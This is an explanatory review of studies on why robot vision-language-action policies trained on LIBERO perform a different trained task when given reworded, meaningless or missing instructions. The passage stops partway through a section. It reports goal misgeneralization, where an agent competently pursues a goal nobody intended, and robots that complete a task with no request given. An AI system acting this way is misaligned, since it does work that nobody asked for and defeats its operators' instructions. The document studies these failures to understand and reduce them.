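# Why instruction-following agents perform a familiar trained task when the wording is unfamiliar

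## How language-conditioned policies are trained, and what can follow an unfamiliar instruction

A language-conditioned policy is a learned rule that chooses an agent's actions based on what the agent observes and a written instruction. Researchers write it as π(a | o, ℓ), the probability of taking action a given observation o and instruction ℓ. Most of the evidence on how wording affects these policies comes from robot studies. In those studies, the observation comes from cameras and the arm's sensors, the instruction is a short sentence such as "turn on the stove", and an action is a small movement of the arm or gripper.

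Users sometimes request a trained task in words that were absent from training, which is called an unfamiliar phrasing here. A policy given an unfamiliar phrasing sometimes carries out a different task from its training, competently and to the end. For example, a robot asked in new words to turn on the stove might pick up a bowl and set it on the burner. Turning on the stove is then the commanded task, and placing the bowl is the substitute task.

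### Behaviour cloning

Most of these robot policies learn by behaviour cloning, which is imitation in a fairly literal sense. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while the system records what the robot observed and what the person made it do at each moment. Training then adjusts the policy until, for each recorded observation and the instruction that goes with it, the policy outputs the recorded action. For K tasks, where task k has instruction ℓₖ and a set of demonstrations Dₖ, the objective that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) give in *LIBERO* amounts to

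minimise over π:  (1/K) Σₖ E over Dₖ [ Σₜ L( π(oₜ, ℓₖ), aₜ ) ]

Here oₜ is everything observed up to step t, aₜ is the demonstrator's action, and L is a penalty for predicting some other action (for instance, the negative log-likelihood of aₜ).

The formula has no term for whether the stove ends up on or for what ℓₖ means. The instruction is only an input for predicting actions, and any way of using it that gets the training actions right gives the same loss. If each of ten tasks has one fixed sentence, a policy could in principle treat the sentences as arbitrary labels. Liu and colleagues tested something close to this and found that policies given pretrained language embeddings (lists of numbers that encode a sentence's content) did no better than policies given only task numbers. Those policies were small networks that learned tasks one after another, so the result is better evidence of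 what the training data permit than of what current policies do.

*Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models* (Cachet, Dance and Sigaud, 2024) describes an alternative to behaviour cloning that controls a simulated humanoid in two steps. A vision-language model first finds a body pose whose rendered image matches the text. A separate policy, trained by reinforcement learning without any text, then moves the body into that pose. If the humanoid ends up in the wrong position, one can inspect the chosen pose to see whether the text-matching or the control went wrong. A cloned policy usually goes straight from words and pixels to movements, and the lack of an intermediate goal to inspect is a large part of why a substitute task is hard to interpret.

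### What pretraining supplies and what fine-tuning adds

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model and trained to output motor actions. Developers typically keep the pretrained network as a backbone to interpret images and text, and many attach an action decoder. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes that these decoders range from simple linear mappings to diffusion models, which produce an action by removing noise step by step. OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, which recur in the experiments, are all VLAs.

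The backbone should already encode relations between words that a small robot dataset cannot teach, such as that a hob is part of a stove and a cupboard is much like a cabinet. Fine-tuning then adds the movements for a particular robot and kitchen, using very little language. In the LIBERO benchmark, each task has 50 demonstrations and one instruction. Demonstrations of one instruction also tend to follow a narrow range of trajectories, as *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) points out, so a given instruction almost always occurs with the same motion. Larger robot datasets are repetitive as well. An audit cited in *LangGap* (2026) found that fewer than 2% of the instructions in VLA training datasets are linguistically unique.

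Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIBERO-Para* that fine-tuning on so little data can overfit a policy to the exact phrasing of its training instructions. The standard LIBERO evaluation cannot detect this because it tests the policy on the same instructions.

Freezing the language part of the model preserves what it has learned about words, but the policy may still not use that learning to choose actions. In *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies*, Kirouane, Giaples and Petrocheilos (2026) froze a multilingual text network and trained only the modules that decode actions. After fine-tuning on English sentences alone, the policy completed 98.2% of tasks commanded in English and 9.0% of tasks commanded in Greek. When given the Greek sentence for a different task, it scored 7.6%, so the correct Greek sentence barely helped. Changing the language is far more drastic than rewording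 an English instruction, but the result shows that the text network can represent a word that the action decoder has not learned to use.

### The four LIBERO suites

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark of 130 household manipulation tasks. Each task has a starting arrangement of objects, an instruction, and a goal predicate, which the simulator uses to check whether the task is complete. For "put the bowl on the plate", the predicate is On(bowl, plate). Liu and colleagues grouped the tasks into LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal, with ten tasks each, and LIBERO-100, with 90 short tasks and ten long ones. VLA papers usually report the ten long tasks as a fourth suite, called LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10.

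The suites differ a great deal in how much a policy needs the instruction. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) established the suites' structure for *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* by parsing the task files. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of these differences by training one VLA with instructions and another on camera images alone, then testing both on all four suites.

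| Suite | Scenes | What varies between tasks | Success, trained with instructions | Success, trained on images only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO-Goal | 1 | The goal itself | 97.4% | 9.8% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 1 | Which of two identical bowls goes on the plate | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | 10 | Which object goes in the basket | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO-Long | 9 | The goal, usually in two parts, and nearly always the scene | 92.0% | 86.0% |

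In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks start from the same kitchen scene. Four of them move the bowl: onto the plate, the stove or the cabinet, or into the top drawer, which the robot must open first. Two move the wine bottle, to a rack or to the top of the cabinet. The remaining four are to open the middle drawer, put the cream cheese in the bowl, push the plate to the front of the stove, and turn the stove on. The first camera image is compatible with all ten, so only the instruction specifies which one the policy should do. A policy that performed the same task whatever the instruction would score 10%, and the image-only model scored almost exactly that.

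In LIBERO-Object, the instruction names the object to pick up, but a policy can learn to identify it from the layout because each target comes with its own arrangement of other objects. One layout means the ketchup, for example, and another means the milk. In LIBERO-Long, eight of the nine scenes host only one task. The shortcut is less obvious in LIBERO-Spatial, where the instruction specifies which of two identical bowls to move. The starting arrangement also changes from task to task, however, and the image-only model evidently inferred most of the answer from that.

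Lian and colleagues put the point in terms of information. The mutual information between instruction and action, once the observation is known, cannot exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene:

I(ℓ; a | o) ≤ H(ℓ | o)

Where the layout identifies the task, H(ℓ | o) is close to zero, so the instruction can barely improve the prediction of actions. At the start of a LIBERO-Goal episode, with ten equally common tasks, H(ℓ | o) is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

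A policy could therefore reach a 98% success rate on LIBERO-Object whether or not it uses the instruction. A simple test is a wrong-instruction control, in which researchers give the policy another task's instruction and check whether its behaviour changes. Kirouane and colleagues ran one on LIBERO-Long. Their policy completed the scene's own task in 87.8% of episodes with the correct English sentence and in 83.4% with an incorrect one.

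A policy can still depend on the instruction when the scene alone identifies the task. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three trained VLAs without instructions. OpenVLA-OFT still scored 98.2% on LIBERO-Object, while π0 fell from 98.8% to 26.8%. π0 therefore depended on the text in some way, but it may not have understood it, because a missing instruction is itself an unfamiliar input and could disrupt a policy for that reason alone.

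For questions about phrasing, then, LIBERO-Goal is the informative suite. Success there at least requires the policy to distinguish the sentences.

### Five outcomes and one score

Kim and colleagues include "turn on the hob" among their rewordings of "turn on the stove". If a policy receives the reworded instruction in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen, broadly five things can happen.

| Outcome | What the arm might do | Commanded goal predicate | Any other task's predicate |
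| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commanded task done | Turns the stove's knob | True | False |
| Commanded task attempted and missed | Reaches the knob and slips off it | False | False |
| Another trained task completed | Places the bowl on the stove | False | True |
| Incoherent motion | Wanders until time runs out | False | False |
| No motion | Stays where it started | False | False |

The standard success rate uses only the third column. A robot with one episode of each kind would score 20%, and so would a robot that succeeded once and placed the bowl well in the other four episodes, but their failures can point to different problems. Slipping off the knob suggests a problem with motor control, whereas a well-placed bowl shows that motor control is fine and that something went wrong between reading the instruction and choosing the task. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge this limit of the success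 rate in their experiment. They scored only the commanded goal, so their results don't show what the robot did in the failed episodes.

Checking every task's predicate at the end of an episode shows whether the policy completed a task other than the one instructed. Kirouane and colleagues do this, as do Xie and Alanwar (2026) in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, and most of what researchers know about substitute tasks depends on it. The method still doesn't distinguish between a near miss, a wandering arm and a motionless one, and these cases can make up a large share of episodes. When Xie and Alanwar swapped instructions on LIBERO-Object, π0.5 completed neither the instructed task nor the scene's usual one in 42% of episodes. Fang and colleagues use a finer measure, a "grounding rate" that records whether the gripper touches the object the instruction names, which helps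 identify near misses.

Counts of completed substitute tasks understate how often a policy attempts the wrong task. If a robot starts to put the bowl on the stove but drops it halfway, every predicate remains false and the attempt isn't counted.

### Wrong goals and missing skills

When a robot performs the wrong task well, its behavior resembles what AI safety researchers call goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing an unintended goal in a situation that differs from training. Two papers from 2022 define the term slightly differently.

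*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) considers an agent trained to maximise a reward R. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little of R in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise some other reward R′. The paper makes "appears to optimise" precise by comparing two probabilities of the agent's trajectory τ. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability that an agent pursuing some reward would produce τ, averaged over a prior on possible rewards. The second, p_dev(τ), is the probability that a "device", a policy that follows a fixed rule without optimising anything, would produce τ, averaged over a prior on devices. A policy meets the definition when its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average.

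Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. If the agent instead dies or gets stuck on the way, they count that as a failure of capability.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) drop the restriction to reinforcement learning, so their definition also covers policies trained by imitation. It requires that the model's behaviour in the test setting be inconsistent with the intended goal but consistent with another, and that the model have the capabilities the intended goal needs in that setting. They provisionally count a model as capable of a task if it would need little tuning or prompting to perform the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Behaviour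 is consistent with a goal if one can view it as accomplishing that goal, whether or not the model represents the goal internally or wants anything.

The added requirement changes how some agents are classified. If an agent competently does the wrong thing but could not have done the right thing in the new setting, Langosco and colleagues' definition can count this as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues' definition counts it as a capability failure, meaning that the agent lacks a skill the intended task needs. How either definition classifies substitute tasks depends partly on whether understanding the new sentence is one of those skills.

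It also matters whether the policy chooses its substitute task at random. In LIBERO-Goal, each instruction has one correct task and nine wrong ones. A policy that picked randomly among the wrong ones would look as if it had no instruction and was guessing. If it keeps performing the same wrong task, or if particular words lead to particular wrong tasks, that pattern is evidence about how the policy gets from a sentence to an action.

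## What robot policies did under unfamiliar, meaningless or missing instructions

Researchers have tested robot policies on three kinds of instruction that did not appear in training: reworded instructions, which phrase a trained task in an unfamiliar way; meaningless instructions, such as "xxx" or "do something", which contain no usable request; and absent instructions, which are empty strings.

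When the instruction is meaningless or missing, it specifies no task, so the policy can't perform the wrong one in quite the same sense as it can with unfamiliar wording. Those tests are still useful because they show what a policy does when the text gives it no information about the task. A policy that can't interpret a reworded instruction may well do the same.

The evidence comes almost entirely from simulation. Every policy below had learned from LIBERO demonstrations, and most of the tests took place in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen. The policies range from around half a billion parameters to more than 8 billion, and several date from 2026. Kirouane and colleagues also trained a policy on recordings from real robot arms, but they had no arm to run it on, so they could only measure how well it predicted the recorded movements. That doesn't show which task a robot would have completed.

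### Reworded instructions

In March 2026, Kim and colleagues released LIBERO-Para, a set of 4,092 rewordings of the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions, with about 400 for each. A language model wrote them by changing the name of the object, the way the action was expressed, or both. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the range", "go to the stove and turn it on" and "the stove is still off". Fifteen people checked a random sample of 205 rewordings. By majority vote, they judged that all but one should lead the robot to do the same thing as the original.

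Kim and colleagues then ran seven model configurations on every rewording, with five random seeds each, and changed nothing else about the kitchen.

| Configuration | Success, trained wording | Success, reworded | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 22.8 |
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 71.4% | 26.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four suites | 96.1% | 63.7% | 32.4 |
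| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on LIBERO-Goal only | 97.9% | 64.7% | 33.2 |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% | 35.7 |
| π0.5, only the action decoder fine-tuned | 78.6% | 39.1% | 39.5 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% | 51.9 |

Most of the drop in success came from renaming the object. The OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Goal succeeded 90.0% of the time when a rewording kept the trained noun and 41.7% when the noun changed. Across the seven configurations, this gap ranged from 19.8 to 51.0 points. The pattern held even for very small edits. On average, policies succeeded in 90.8% of episodes when the rewording only added a word such as "carefully", and in 71.8% when it only swapped in a common synonym, as in "turn on the range".

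A likely reason is that the ten training instructions always use the same name for each object, so nothing in the fine-tuning data shows that a stove can also be called a range. Training on more tasks didn't help, since the OpenVLA-OFT model trained on all four suites had the largest gap.

Changes to the action wording also mattered, especially when they turned the command into a question or a hint. The policies succeeded only about a third of the time on the group of rewordings that includes "Is the range hot yet?" These failures are weaker evidence of a language problem than failures on renamed objects, where the instruction is still clearly a request. A person might also hesitate over whether "the stove is still off" is a request, and the human checkers disagreed most over indirect phrasings of this kind.

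*CoBoVLA* (2026) found the same weakness by accident. Some copies of the LIBERO software take the instruction from a different field of the task file, where five of the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions are worded differently. On those five tasks, SmolVLA, a small VLA, succeeded in 37 of 50 episodes with the standard wording and 11 of 50 with the other. Anyone using one of those copies could have mistaken failures caused by the wording for a generally poor policy. The paper's own policy, part of which had trained on thousands of paraphrases, fell from 46 successes to 28.

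Some policies did much better with reworded commands. Kirouane and colleagues reworded the English commands for their own policy, replacing a noun in seven of the ten ("stove" with "hob", "cabinet" with "cupboard"). Success fell by an average of only 4.7 points across three training runs. Xie and Alanwar found almost no loss from their paraphrases on LIBERO-Goal, where OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 97% of episodes and π0.5 in 96%. Both policies are also in the table above, so the choice of rewordings must explain much of the difference. LIBERO-Para includes many deliberately hard ones.

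Training can also remove much of the problem. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports a policy that scored 38 points lower when its instructions were reworded. After further training on the same demonstrations with varied instructions, it scored 2 points higher with reworded instructions than with the originals. A matched policy given the extra training with the original instructions still scored 32 points lower with reworded ones. The varied instructions also helped with phrasings left out of the training. In the same study, rewording hurt only where the policy needed the instruction to succeed, so a test on LIBERO-Object could easily miss the problem.

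### How far the robot strayed

To separate fumbled attempts at the right task from departures to something else, Kim and colleagues compared the paths of the arm. For each task k, they averaged the paths from successful episodes into a reference path x̄ₖ, using only the position of the end of the arm. They then measured how far each failed path x lay from the reference with dynamic time warping. This method matches up the points of two paths even if one arm moved faster than the other, then adds up the gaps between matched points. They counted a failure as a departure from the correct path if

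D(x, x̄ₖ) > max over successful episodes s of D(s, x̄ₖ)

where D is the warped distance divided by the length of the sequence. In other words, the arm strayed further than it had in any successful attempt at the same task.

By this test, between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures were departures, depending on the configuration. The lowest figure was for π0.5 with only its action decoder fine-tuned. That configuration was clumsy even with the trained wording, so it makes sense that more of its failures were slips. For the others, Kim and colleagues conclude that the robots mostly followed the wrong path from the start.

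That conclusion is plausible, but the measurement doesn't fully support it. The distance covers the whole episode, so an arm that reached for the right knob, slipped, and then drifted until time ran out could also exceed the threshold. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter thresholds and found even more departures. But a stricter threshold can only add departures, so this check doesn't rule out such cases.

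The larger limitation of LIBERO-Para's test is that it doesn't identify the task the robot performs instead. If the instruction is "turn on the hob", a robot that places the bowl on the plate and a robot that waves its arm over the table both count as departures. The test therefore shows that rewording often sends the arm somewhere else, but not how often the robot then completes a different task.

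### Which task the robot completed

Kirouane and colleagues checked this directly in September 2026, using Greek instead of reworded English. As with their English-only policy, they started from Cosmos3, an open set of robot-learning models, and kept the text network frozen. They trained the new policy on LIBERO-Goal demonstrations, giving each instruction in English about half the time and in Greek the other half. A language model had produced one fixed Greek sentence for each task. The policy completed 96.4% of tasks when instructed in English and 48.6% when instructed in Greek.

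A further analysis covered a hundred episodes per condition, with all ten goal predicates evaluated at the end of each episode. It included a control with a wrong instruction in Greek. The failure totals below are calculated from the reported percentages, and the English total is an estimate from the 96.4% success rate.

| Instruction | Failures in 100 episodes | Failures that ended with another task completed | Of those, bowl on top of the cabinet |
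| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | About 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Greek | About 51 | 42 (82%) | 29 |
| Another task's Greek sentence | About 94 | 74 (79%) | 38 |

In most of the Greek failures, the robot thus carried out a different task well. Of these 42 substitutions, 29 were putting the bowl on top of the cabinet, whereas an even spread across the nine wrong tasks would have given each about five. The policy also performs that task especially well on command. When the Greek sentence asked for the wine bottle on top of the cabinet, the robot put the bowl there eight times, getting the destination right but the object wrong.

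None of the English failures, of which there were only about four, ended with any task completed. If English failures led to a substitute task as often as Greek ones did, the probability of seeing none in four would be about 0.1%. If half of them did, it would be about 6%. The comparison is therefore good evidence that failures differ between the two languages, but it can't show that English failures never end in a substitute task.

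Kirouane and colleagues see the similarity between 82% and 79% as a sign that Greek failures come from poor comprehension, with the policy behaving as though it had received an unrelated command. The control is hard to interpret that way because it counts an episode as a failure whenever the robot doesn't do the task that the starting state belongs to. A robot that correctly followed the substituted Greek sentence would therefore count among the 79%. This policy follows roughly half of its Greek sentences, so it was probably following the substituted sentence in a fair number of those 74 episodes, and the similarity of the two percentages may be partly a coincidence.

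The Greek instructions may not have been new to the policy. The failure count matches the policy's success rate on the Greek sentences from training, so the test probably used those same sentences. If so, the policy had seen the wording before but learned it badly. The result shows that a policy can respond to wording it handles poorly by completing another task, but it is only indirect evidence about how policies respond to new English phrasings.

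The analysis covers one policy from one training run. Retraining with another random seed raised success on Greek instructions to 80.2%, so the share of substitutes and the favoured task could easily change too.

### Meaningless and absent instructions

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave an early and much simpler demonstration in *LIBERO-PRO*. They replaced "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx" and "fdsgfdsgsd", and the arm still followed nearly the same path and reached for the salad dressing. They present this as a sign that the instruction contributes little to the policy's decisions. However, this is a single illustrated example, from a scene where the arrangement of objects already indicates the task. The robot also performed the original task rather than substituting a different one.

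Xie and Alanwar found that on LIBERO-Object, where the layout reveals the task, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate stayed at 97 to 100% with gibberish instructions, while π0.5's fell to between 62 and 72% with unreadable ones. In the LIBERO-Goal kitchen, where the layout does not reveal the task, OpenVLA-OFT completed the intended task in only 10 to 13% of episodes and π0.5 in 7 to 12% when the instruction was gibberish or an empty string.

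Xie and Alanwar checked every goal predicate and found that, despite those low scores, each policy was carrying out a default task, the one it completes most often without a usable instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's default was turning on the stove or putting the bowl on the stove. The robot got the intended task right only when it was the default.

The policies also received instructions that were damaged but still partly readable. With only the content words left, OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 74% of episodes and π0.5 in 82%. With words deleted at random, the rates were 67% and 77%. The policies thus completed the task less often as the text deteriorated, but the decline was gradual, and a few remaining words were often enough for them to select the right task.

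In the most detailed study of these conditions, *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (October 2026), Jang, Choi and colleagues tested six checkpoints, which are saved versions of trained models. They used 200 starting states in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen and kept the states and random seeds the same for every instruction, so any difference in behaviour must come from the instruction.

They sorted each episode into one of four categories:

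- The robot completed some task in the scene.
- It touched an object or fixture but completed nothing.
- It moved at least 5 cm without touching anything.
- It never started, which means that it touched nothing and stayed within 5 cm of its initial position.

When the instruction was empty, each of the six checkpoints moved in all 200 of its episodes. They also moved in every episode when the instruction was "do something" or "xxx". Five of the six often completed a task.

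| Checkpoint | Success, trained instruction | Any task completed, empty | Any task completed, "do something" | Any task completed, "xxx" | Default task (episodes out of 200 with an empty instruction) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% | Bowl on the plate (119) |
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by Jang and colleagues | 92.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% | Wine bottle on the rack (52) |
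| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% | Bowl on the plate (70) |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% | Bowl on top of the cabinet (45) |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% | Bowl on the plate (53) |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | Turn on the stove (5) |

The robots' movement is not very surprising, because the policies were never trained on an example of waiting. Every demonstration in the training data starts with an instruction and ends with a completed task, and some versions of the data leave out the moments when the robot stands still. But it is not obvious from the training data that a robot with no instruction would settle on one task and complete it.

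With an empty instruction, the GR00T model that Jang and colleagues fine-tuned completed some task in 63.0% of episodes, but it completed the task that went with the starting state in only 6.5%. The usual success rate counts only that task, so it would have missed most of these completions.

The default task differs between checkpoints, even though all six were tested in the same kitchen. π0.5, Evo-1 and Fast-WAM default to putting the bowl on the plate. As far as their documentation shows, all three were also trained on LIBERO-Spatial, where every task ends with the bowl on the plate. The fine-tuned GR00T defaults to the wine bottle. Unequal numbers of demonstrations in its kitchen training data can't explain this, because that data contained exactly 20 demonstrations of each task.

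A policy also doesn't always perform its default task. The fine-tuned GR00T turned on the stove in 45 episodes, nearly as often as it put the wine bottle on the rack. When Jang and colleagues reran the GR00T checkpoints from the same starting state with a different seed for the random noise in the actions, they got the same outcome only 47 to 65% of the time.

SmolVLA is the exception in the table. With an empty instruction, its gripper touched the stove first in 198 of 200 episodes, then nearly always failed to do anything with it. These may have been failed attempts to turn the stove on. SmolVLA was also the least reliable checkpoint with trained instructions, so the experiment can't distinguish a policy with no default task from one that has a default task but performs it badly.

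### Whether meaningless text has the same effect as no text

Most of the checkpoints behaved similarly whether the instruction was meaningless or absent. The number of tasks they completed differed by at most 23 in 200 episodes, and their most common task usually stayed the same. Evo-1 was a marginal exception. With "do something", it put the bowl on the stove 42 times and on the plate 41 times.

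An empty instruction and "do something" are still worth treating as separate conditions, because the words "do something" had some effect on SmolVLA's movement even though they named no task. With an empty instruction, SmolVLA almost always touched the stove, but with "do something" it touched nothing in 153 of 200 episodes. In those episodes the arm wandered through the air, typically reaching about 42 cm from where it began.

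The LeRobot version of GR00T N1.7 replaces an empty instruction with "Perform the task." unless the user changes that setting, so a researcher who believes they are testing a missing instruction may be testing a vague one.

Jang and colleagues also measured how far each policy's first actions for a given instruction were from its first actions for an empty string, starting from the same observation. For their fine-tuned GR00T, the median distance was 0.18 for "xxx" and 0.23 for "do something", compared with 2.67 for a trained instruction. When they repeated the same instruction with different random noise, 95% of the distances were below 1.18. This checkpoint's first actions were therefore practically the same after meaningless text as after no text.

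A safeguard based on this comparison holds the arm still when the distance is too small. It worked well on five checkpoints, where it wrongly blocked at most 5% of trained instructions. On π0.5 it blocked 22% of trained instructions and let through 34% of the "xxx" episodes. One of the tasks it often blocked was π0.5's default task. This weakness is inherent to the method, because an instruction for the default task and an empty string should produce similar movements.

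### Another task's instruction and impossible requests

To rule out the possibility that robots that act without an instruction ignore instructions altogether, Jang and colleagues gave the policies instructions in trained wording that did not match the starting state. Their fine-tuned GR00T completed the instructed task in 92.0% of episodes and NVIDIA's version in 96.0%, about as often as when the instruction and starting state matched. With an empty instruction and the same starting states, they completed those tasks in only 3.0% and 5.0% of episodes.

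Trained wording therefore strongly controls what these two checkpoints do, and their default behaviour appears when the text fails to select a task. Jang and colleagues ran this control experiment only on the two GR00T checkpoints, but Xie and Alanwar found a similar result with OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which each completed 97% of swapped tasks in the same kitchen.

Jang and colleagues then wrote instructions that sound like tasks but can't be carried out. Some ask for impossible actions, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red". The two GR00T checkpoints never held still when given these, and completed an ordinary kitchen task in 61.0% and 73.0% of episodes. Others name something that isn't there, such as "open the refrigerator door". The fine-tuned GR00T, the only one of the six original checkpoints given these, completed a task in 63.5% of episodes.

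These impossible requests are closer to a rewording than "xxx" is, because they are proper sentences with a verb and an object. Several even contain words from training, such as "cream cheese" and "cabinet". The two checkpoints chose different tasks, and Jang and colleagues leave open whether the robot chose tasks with the same objects because of those words.

### Attempts to make the robot wait

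Jang and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, telling the robot to wait, by putting the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before the empty and meaningless instructions. The sentence never kept a robot still. For three checkpoints, it increased the number of tasks completed without a request, and for most checkpoints it changed which task the robot performed. The policies had no training examples in which such a sentence meant waiting, and it seems to have influenced the choice of task as other text does.

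They also put the sentence in front of trained instructions, where it should have made no difference. This in effect tests rewording, since the full original command is still there. π0.5 was unaffected at 96.0%, but Fast-WAM fell from 95.5% to 82.0%, Evo-1 from 92.0% to 80.0%, and SmolVLA from 75.5% to 1.0%. Kim and colleagues found that adding a word such as "carefully" did little harm, but these drops show that extra words are not always harmless.

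In a more serious attempt, Jang and colleagues tried to teach a policy to wait. They fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 again on the same demonstrations, but replaced about 15% of the instructions with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and made staying still the correct action for those examples. They trained three versions with different seeds.

The three versions never completed a task in 1,800 episodes where the instruction was an empty string, "do something" or "xxx". Without this training, the same model had completed a task in 60.5 to 63.0% of episodes. The versions also stayed away from objects when given neutral sentences not seen in training, such as "the sky is blue". They still followed trained instructions in 91.5 to 95.0% of episodes. But only one version reliably kept its arm in place. The arms of the other two often drifted more than 5 cm because tiny movements added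 up over an episode.

The training had no such effect on requests for absent objects. Given an instruction such as "open the refrigerator door", all three versions started moving every time and completed some other task in 66 to 70% of episodes, about the same as the 63.5% for the model without the training. Jang and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to recognize the surface features of a non-task, but not to judge whether the scene allows the task.

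An unfamiliar rewording such as "turn on the hob" also looks like a task. Jang and colleagues didn't test whether their fine-tuned versions would wait when they failed to recognise a rewording, but the results for absent objects suggest that they would act anyway.

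## The view that wording acts as a lookup key for trained tasks

A policy that is told to "open the refrigerator door" and completes an ordinary kitchen task instead behaves rather like a lookup table that has no entry for the request and returns the closest one. One explanation of substitute tasks is that this is almost literally what happens. On this view, the policy matches the sentence to the most similar trained instruction and performs the movements that went with it, without ever working out what the sentence means.

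*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, released in September 2026, makes the most developed case for this view and calls the pattern "instruction-action binding". On this account, the instruction selects a familiar family of movements, and camera images then guide the arm through it. A policy can therefore respond to both words and images and still do the wrong task.

The idea predates current VLAs. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that task numbers worked as well as real sentences, and suggested that sentence embeddings were acting as a bag of words that only distinguished the tasks. But they ran that comparison on LIBERO-Long, where a policy can do well from the scene alone, even if the wording gives it no usable key.

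### Two policies that fit the same demonstrations

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* contrasts two idealised policies. A grounded policy works out what the words refer to, r(ℓ), finds that thing in the current observation o, and acts on the result:

π_ground(a | o, ℓ) = π( a | g(o, r(ℓ)) )

If someone moves the wine bottle, g returns a new location and the arm goes there.

A lookup policy compares the instruction with every trained instruction ℓⱼ and takes the nearest:

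π_lookup(a | o, ℓ) = π( a | k(ℓ) ), where k(ℓ) = argminⱼ d( f(ℓ), f(ℓⱼ) )

Here f turns a sentence into a list of numbers, d measures the distance between two such lists, and k(ℓ) is the trained task whose instruction is closest to ℓ. The observation no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the choice of task doesn't depend on what is in the scene. The formula also cannot return "none of these", because some trained instruction is always the nearest, however odd the sentence.

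These two policies would behave very differently in a rearranged kitchen, but the demonstrations can't tell them apart:

1. Each training sentence belongs to one task. The nearest trained instruction to a training sentence is that sentence itself, at distance zero, so the lookup always finds the right entry.
2. The demonstrations of one instruction follow a narrow family of movements. Once the lookup has the entry, it knows almost exactly how the arm should move.
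3. The grounded policy finds the bottle in the image and reaches for it. In the demonstrations the bottle always stands in about the same place, so the arm makes the same movements.
4. The training loss scores only the movements, so both policies get about the same loss.

The same argument works for the particular loss that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 use, which is called flow matching. Training mixes a demonstrated action a with random noise a₀ to get aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + ta, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action, a − a₀. Under squared error, the best possible prediction is an average:

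v*(aₜ, t | o, ℓ) = E[ a − a₀ | aₜ, t, o, ℓ ]

If k(ℓ) almost determines a, then replacing o and ℓ with k(ℓ) hardly changes this average, so a network that used only the key could reach a low loss.

This shows only that the training data permit a lookup. Pretraining or the details of optimisation could still favour the grounded solution. More of the same data would not fix the problem, however, because extra demonstrations from the same layout fit both policies equally well. The researchers checked this by training π0.5 on 25%, 50% and 100% of the original LIBERO demonstrations. With all three amounts, success after a change in object positions or in the request stayed at least 34 points below success on the trained tasks.

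### A worked example with word overlap

The lookup formula doesn't specify how to measure the distance between sentences. A crude choice is word overlap, the number of distinct words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. A user in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen who wants the wine bottle on the cabinet might say "set the merlot on top of the cabinet".

| Trained instruction | Shared words | All distinct words | Overlap |
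| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| put the bowl on top of the cabinet | 5 | 9 | 0.56 |
| put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet | 5 | 10 | 0.50 |
| open the middle drawer of the cabinet | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |
| turn on the stove | 2 | 9 | 0.22 |

The bowl sentence is the closer match, so a lookup policy moves the bowl. It gets the destination right and the object wrong, as Kirouane and colleagues' robot sometimes did when instructed in Greek. Both trained sentences share the same five words with the request, and the correct one matches less closely only because "wine bottle" is two words and "bowl" is one.

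A single trained word can reverse the result. "Set the wine on top of the cabinet" scores 0.67 against the correct sentence and 0.56 against the bowl sentence. "Turn on the hob" scores 0.60 against "turn on the stove", with nothing else above 0.29. So a lookup fails only when the new wording is closer to some other trained instruction than to the correct one, which depends on what the other instructions are.

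The example shows how a nearest match can go wrong, but real policies don't count words. The word "merlot" appears many times in a language network's pretraining text, so the network may well represent it close to "wine bottle". The internal state that drives the arm also depends on the camera images as well as the sentence. Empirically, word similarity only partly predicts what π0.5 does.

### The 381 probes

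*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* examines what policies do when they fail. It reports 381 runs of π0.5 across the four LIBERO suites, each with either the instruction or the scene changed. An annotator compared the video of each run with the original task, the changed request and the other trained tasks.

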